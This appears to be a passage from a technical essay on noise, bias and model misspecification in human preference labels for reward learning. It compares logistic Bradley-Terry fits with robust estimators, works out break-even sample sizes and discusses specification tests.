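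People also contradict themselves when they score one item at a time. *RLHF May Not Reflect Genuine Preferences* (Ghafouri, Choi and colleagues, 2026) describes an annotator who scored the same exchange of greetings 10, 50 and 100 on different occasions. In a second dataset, annotators rated how harmful prompts were on a scale from 0 to 100. When the same annotator rated two prompts with the same meaning but different wording, the scores differed by more than 30 points in 16.7% of pairs.

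Such errors may not cancel out. The less consistent annotators rated prompts 13 points less harmful on average, and removing highly inconsistent ones changed the majority's verdict on 18.6% of prompts. Ghafouri and colleagues see a directional bias that standard noise models handle badly. Random answering could explain part of it, since random scores average 50 and lower the mean wherever most people give high scores. But inattention doesn't seem to explain everything, since the contradictions persist among annotators who pass attention checks.

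A large dataset can look reliable even when most of its raters share a bias. *LLMAdBench* (2026), a benchmark of human preferences about advertising in chatbot responses, split its data into random halves and found nearly the same preferences in each, with a reliability of about 0.97. Random errors cancel when many ratings are averaged. A shared bias doesn't cancel, but it affects both halves equally, so the reliability stays high.

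### Which assumption covers which error

| What goes wrong | What covers it | Price |
|---|---|---|
| All comparisons share a curve, but it isn't logistic | A common unknown curve | A constant multiple of the data |
| Raters are less reliable on some prompts, in a way related to the features | The median restriction | A slower rate |
| Raters answer at random equally often on every pair | A common unknown curve | A constant multiple, plus less information per label |
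| Raters overlook differences on some pairs more than on others | The median restriction, if nothing else sways them | A slower rate, and little information from the neglected pairs |
| Raters favour the response they see first | Shuffling the order | Noisier labels |
| Raters favour long or heavily formatted responses | Measuring these features and including them in the model | More weights to estimate |
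| Raters want different things | No noise assumption | A decision about whose preferences count |

How developers assign raters can determine which row applies. Xing (2026), in *Attention Limited Reward Learning*, reanalysed an experiment in which 25 people judged which of two tilted bars was closer to a target angle. The steepness of their noise curves ranged from 0.45 to 2.70. Suppose half of a team has the lowest steepness and half the highest. If the developers assign raters at random, the team picks the better response 77% of the time at a reward difference of 1 and 90% at a difference of 3. A logistic curve that gives 77% at a difference of 1 would give 98% at a difference of 3, so the logistic formula is wrong, but all prompts still share one curve. If the half with the steeper curves rates only coding prompts and the other half only advice prompts, the prompts no longer share one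 curve either.

*What Wins a Vote?* (2026) accounts for presentation effects by adding differences in length and formatting to a Bradley-Terry model of votes on Compar:IA, a French chatbot arena. A chatbot's score then measures preference after adjusting for those features, which isn't the same as pure skill.

Disagreement about values isn't noise. Suppose 60% of raters want answers to medical questions to begin by recommending a doctor, and 40% want the information straight away. Under the median restriction, the 40% count as mistaken. More labels would make the estimate of the majority's preference more precise without making the minority wrong.

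Asking the same people again helps separate noise from settled preference, because answers that change reflect noise. It can't show when raters interpret the question differently. Ghafouri and colleagues give the example of "helpful", which one annotator may take to mean informative and another emotionally supportive. Both would answer consistently, and the remedy is clearer instructions.

Disagreement among raters can look like irrational choice. If a third of raters rank three responses A, B, C, another third B, C, A and the rest C, A, B, then two thirds prefer A to B, two thirds B to C, and two thirds C to A. The majority's preferences form a cycle, although every individual is consistent. For this reason, Birnbaum (2020) argues in *Reanalysis of Butler and Pogrebna (2018) using true and error model* that tests of weak stochastic transitivity can't properly compare transitive and intransitive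 models that allow a mixture of preferences.

### The same error rate can do very different damage

Yu (2026), in *Ordinal Credit Assignment*, trained a simulated lander using only comparisons between its attempts. With correct labels, the lander's average final score was 262. Yu then introduced different kinds of error, each reversing about 25% of the labels.

| Errors in the labels | Final score without a critic | Final score with a critic |
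|---|---|---|
| None | 262 | 258 |
| Independent of the difference in quality | 70 | 259 |
| Concentrated near ties | 258 | 261 |
| From position bias | 250 | 263 |

Independent flips at a rate of 25% halve the average signal in every comparison, including the clearest ones. Errors near ties leave the clear comparisons almost intact, and position bias adds only random variation if the order is unrelated to the lander's actions. The critic is a model that learns from the same comparisons to predict which attempt will do better from its current state. Subtracting its prediction removes variation unrelated to the latest action, which was enough to make even independent flips harmless.

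Errors near ties are harmless only if there are enough clear comparisons. When Yu used a language model as the judge, it was right on 53% of comparisons between nearly tied crashes, and early in training almost every comparison was between two crashes. Only 27% of the resulting attempts landed, compared with 92% when the labels were correct. Maximum score has a similar weakness because it relies on comparisons that are nearly tied. An error rate averaged over all pairs is therefore a poor guide to how many comparisons a method will need.

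### Equal value or unnoticed difference?

Xing models a rater with limited attention. The log-odds of choosing the first response are

η + βΔ,

where Δ is the reward difference the rater would find after careful thought, β is attention, and η is a pull towards one response for other reasons, such as its position or format. An even split can mean that the responses are equally good, or that one contains a serious error nobody noticed. The information in a label about Δ is proportional to β² near an even split, so raters who pay half as much attention must provide four times as many labels. Labels alone reveal only the sum η + βΔ, so without further assumptions no number of them can separate its parts.

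Attention that varies between pairs can reverse a ranking even when η is zero and most raters prefer the better response in every pair. Suppose responses A, B and C have true values of 2, 1 and 0. Raters prefer A to B 60% of the time, A to C 60% of the time, and B to C 88% of the time, because the flaw that separates B from C is easy to see. With equal numbers of each comparison, a Bradley-Terry fit scores A about 0.98 above C and B about 1.11 above C, so it wrongly ranks B first. Collecting more data increases the statistical confidence in that ranking.

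The median restriction allows these raters and gives the right order. It fails if the pull η is stronger than βΔ and in the opposite direction. This is most likely when attention is low, as with a fluent answer that has a hidden mistake.

### Calculating the break-even

A trusted model with misspecification bias B has a mean squared error of

B² + V/n,

where V/n is its sampling variance with n comparisons. A robust method without bias has a mean squared error of C²n^(−2r). In the earlier simulations with two features, the logistic fit had an error of 0.101 radians at n = 1,000 and maximum score had 0.242. This gives V ≈ 10.2 and, with r = 1/3, C ≈ 2.42.

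The logistic model was correct in those simulations, so we have to add an assumed bias, B. With B = 0.1, the logistic fit is still better at 1,000 comparisons, with a total error of 0.142. At 12,600 comparisons, both methods have an error of about 0.104. At 100,000, the logistic error is still 0.101, while the maximum score error has fallen to 0.052.

For comparison, the table includes smoothed maximum score, using the constant from the earlier length example and the best possible bandwidth. The last column is for an unbiased method with variance (4/3)V/n, like the efficient estimator in the earlier case where an unknown curve increases the data needed by a third.

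| Assumed bias in radians | Maximum score wins from | Smoothed maximum score wins from | Ordinary-rate method wins from |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.10 | 12,600 | 1,500 | 340 |
| 0.05 | 107,000 | 11,000 | 1,400 |
| 0.02 | 1.7 million | 130,000 | 8,500 |
| 0.01 | 14 million | 780,000 | 34,000 |

Halving the bias multiplies the break-even number of comparisons by about eight for maximum score and by four for the ordinary-rate method. In the made-up examples from earlier sections, the bias ranged from 0.07 radians, when random answers made correctness look less valuable, to 0.39 radians, when raters judged longer responses more reliably. With a bias of 0.39 radians, maximum score would reach break-even within the first few hundred comparisons.

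The last column applies only if the bias comes from a wrong common curve. If it comes from noise that varies with the features, methods that assume a common curve have a similar bias. Suppose a bias of 0.1 comes half from each cause, and an ordinary-rate method removes only the half due to the wrong curve. The logistic fit is then best up to about 450 comparisons, the ordinary-rate method from there to about 105,000, and maximum score after that.

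These numbers are all for two features. Each method's error depends on d/n, so the break-even number of comparisons grows roughly in proportion to the number of weights. If the constants stayed the same, the break-even for a reward model with 4,000 features and a total bias of 0.1 would be on the order of 1.4 million comparisons for the ordinary-rate method and 50 million for maximum score. Experiments could check these estimates by varying the number of comparisons, which Kallus did not do in the tests on Qwen3.

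### Keeping the wrong model but reducing its variance

A developer with fewer comparisons than the break-even number may gain more by reducing V than by removing B. *Robust Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback for Large Language Models Fine-Tuning* (Ye, Zhou and colleagues, 2025) does this with a second, more flexible preference model. It predicts labels for fresh responses sampled from the original language model, so these responses need no human labels. If the main model is wrong, its weights depend partly on which responses happened to be in the dataset, and averaging over fresh responses removes that dependence. The averaging does not reduce V in large samples if the main model is right.

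The researchers proved that when the model is wrong, their method lowers the variance but leaves the shortfall caused by the error unchanged. On Anthropic's dataset of helpful and harmless dialogues, a GPT judge preferred the method's responses to DPO's in 78% to 81% of comparisons, depending on the sampling temperature. It preferred them to those of the strongest of the nine rival methods in 53% to 64%. The gains were smaller on summaries of Reddit posts, where the researchers had only an approximation of the model that wrote the responses.

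Such large gains without reducing bias suggest that sampling error was a big part of DPO's problem, although win rates can't separate it from bias. Halving V would also raise the break-even point for the ordinary-rate method at a bias of 0.1 from 340 comparisons to about 850.

### What can a specification test detect?

Xing tested whether the log-odds in votes from Chatbot Arena add up to zero around cycles of chatbots, as the Bradley-Terry model requires. Xing dropped ties and rarely compared pairs, which left 15,001 votes on 32 chatbots. Cycles accounted for 4.2% of the variation in the log-odds, against an average of 2.5% in data simulated from the fitted model. Only 0.8% of the simulations reached 4.2%.

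Xing's conclusion that no single score per chatbot can explain the votes is too strong. Single scores with a common curve that isn't logistic can produce the same result, as in the earlier example of three responses. Mixing votes from different prompts and people can also create cycles.

The misfit was only 0.0034 bits per comparison, and probably closer to 0.0013 after allowing for sampling noise. When Xing counted ties as half a win for each side, the evidence weakened to p = 0.06. A significant result like this shows that the model is wrong, but the error may still be too small to change a decision.

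The test cannot detect some serious errors. If raters add a bonus for a confident tone, and the bonus depends only on the response, the Bradley-Terry model fits perfectly with the bonus included in the score. Finding this error requires outside information, such as judgements from experts who had time to check the answers.

A more direct test, which econometricians call a Hausman test, is to fit both models and see whether their estimates differ by more than chance. If the trusted fit is efficient when its model is right, the variance of the difference between the estimates equals the difference between their variances. For the ordinary-rate method in the table, that is V/(3n), which equals B² at the break-even. The bias is then only one standard error of the difference, and a test at the 5% level detects it just 17% of the time. Detecting it 80% of the time takes about eight times as many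 comparisons, or 2,700 instead of 340 for a bias of 0.1. Between those two sample sizes, the robust method is already better, but a developer will often see no significant evidence against the logistic curve.

Comparing predictions on new labels is even less sensitive. A direction that is off by 0.1 radians matches only 0.04 percentage points fewer labels than the true one. Detecting that gap reliably would take more than 800,000 held-out comparisons. Held-out likelihood is less noisy, but it can favour the wrong direction, because a biased logistic fit gets its bias from maximising the logistic likelihood.

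Better predictions from a learned curve don't prove that the logistic curve is wrong. In *Isotonic Bradley-Terry Model for Paired Comparison Data*, a learned curve often predicted simulated results better than the logistic curve did. With large datasets, this was because the true curve wasn't logistic. With small ones, the logistic fit had overfitted, and the learned curve happened to make that fit's predictions less extreme. Too many rounds of refitting made the learned curve overfit as well.

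### Choosing after seeing the data

A natural rule is to use the logistic fit unless a test rejects it. The table gives the mean squared error of this rule in large samples for the ordinary-rate method, as a multiple of the error of a logistic fit without bias.

| Situation | Always logistic | Always robust | Robust only if the test rejects | Average of both estimates |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No bias | 1.00 | 1.33 | 1.09 | 1.08 |
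| Bias 0.1, 340 comparisons | 1.33 | 1.33 | 1.42 | 1.17 |
| Bias 0.1, 1,360 comparisons | 2.33 | 1.33 | 1.81 | 1.42 |
| Bias 0.1, 5,440 comparisons | 6.33 | 1.33 | 1.40 | 2.42 |

At the break-even number of comparisons, using the test to choose between the two methods is worse than always using either one. The test tends to reject when the two estimates are far apart, which is also when the robust estimate is likely to have an unusually large error. A plain average of the two estimates does better at small sample sizes, but it keeps half the bias, so it does worse once the sample is large enough.

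The error bars are also unreliable. At 1,360 comparisons, the test misses the bias 48% of the time, and in those cases the logistic fit's 95% intervals contain the true direction only 79% of the time. Developers make this problem worse, by an amount that is hard to calculate, when they try several curves, bandwidths and filters for inconsistent raters and keep the version they like best.

Developers can avoid much of this by choosing the method before they collect the main dataset. They can use a pilot to estimate V, check whether raters are less reliable on some kinds of prompts, and separate noise from disagreement by including some pairs twice. The pilot will usually be too small to measure a bias of a few hundredths of a radian, so they should calculate the break-even number of comparisons for several plausible biases. If the planned number is far above or below all of these, the choice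 is easy. If it falls in between, the two methods have similar errors at some plausible bias, and the robust one limits the error if the bias turns out to be larger.
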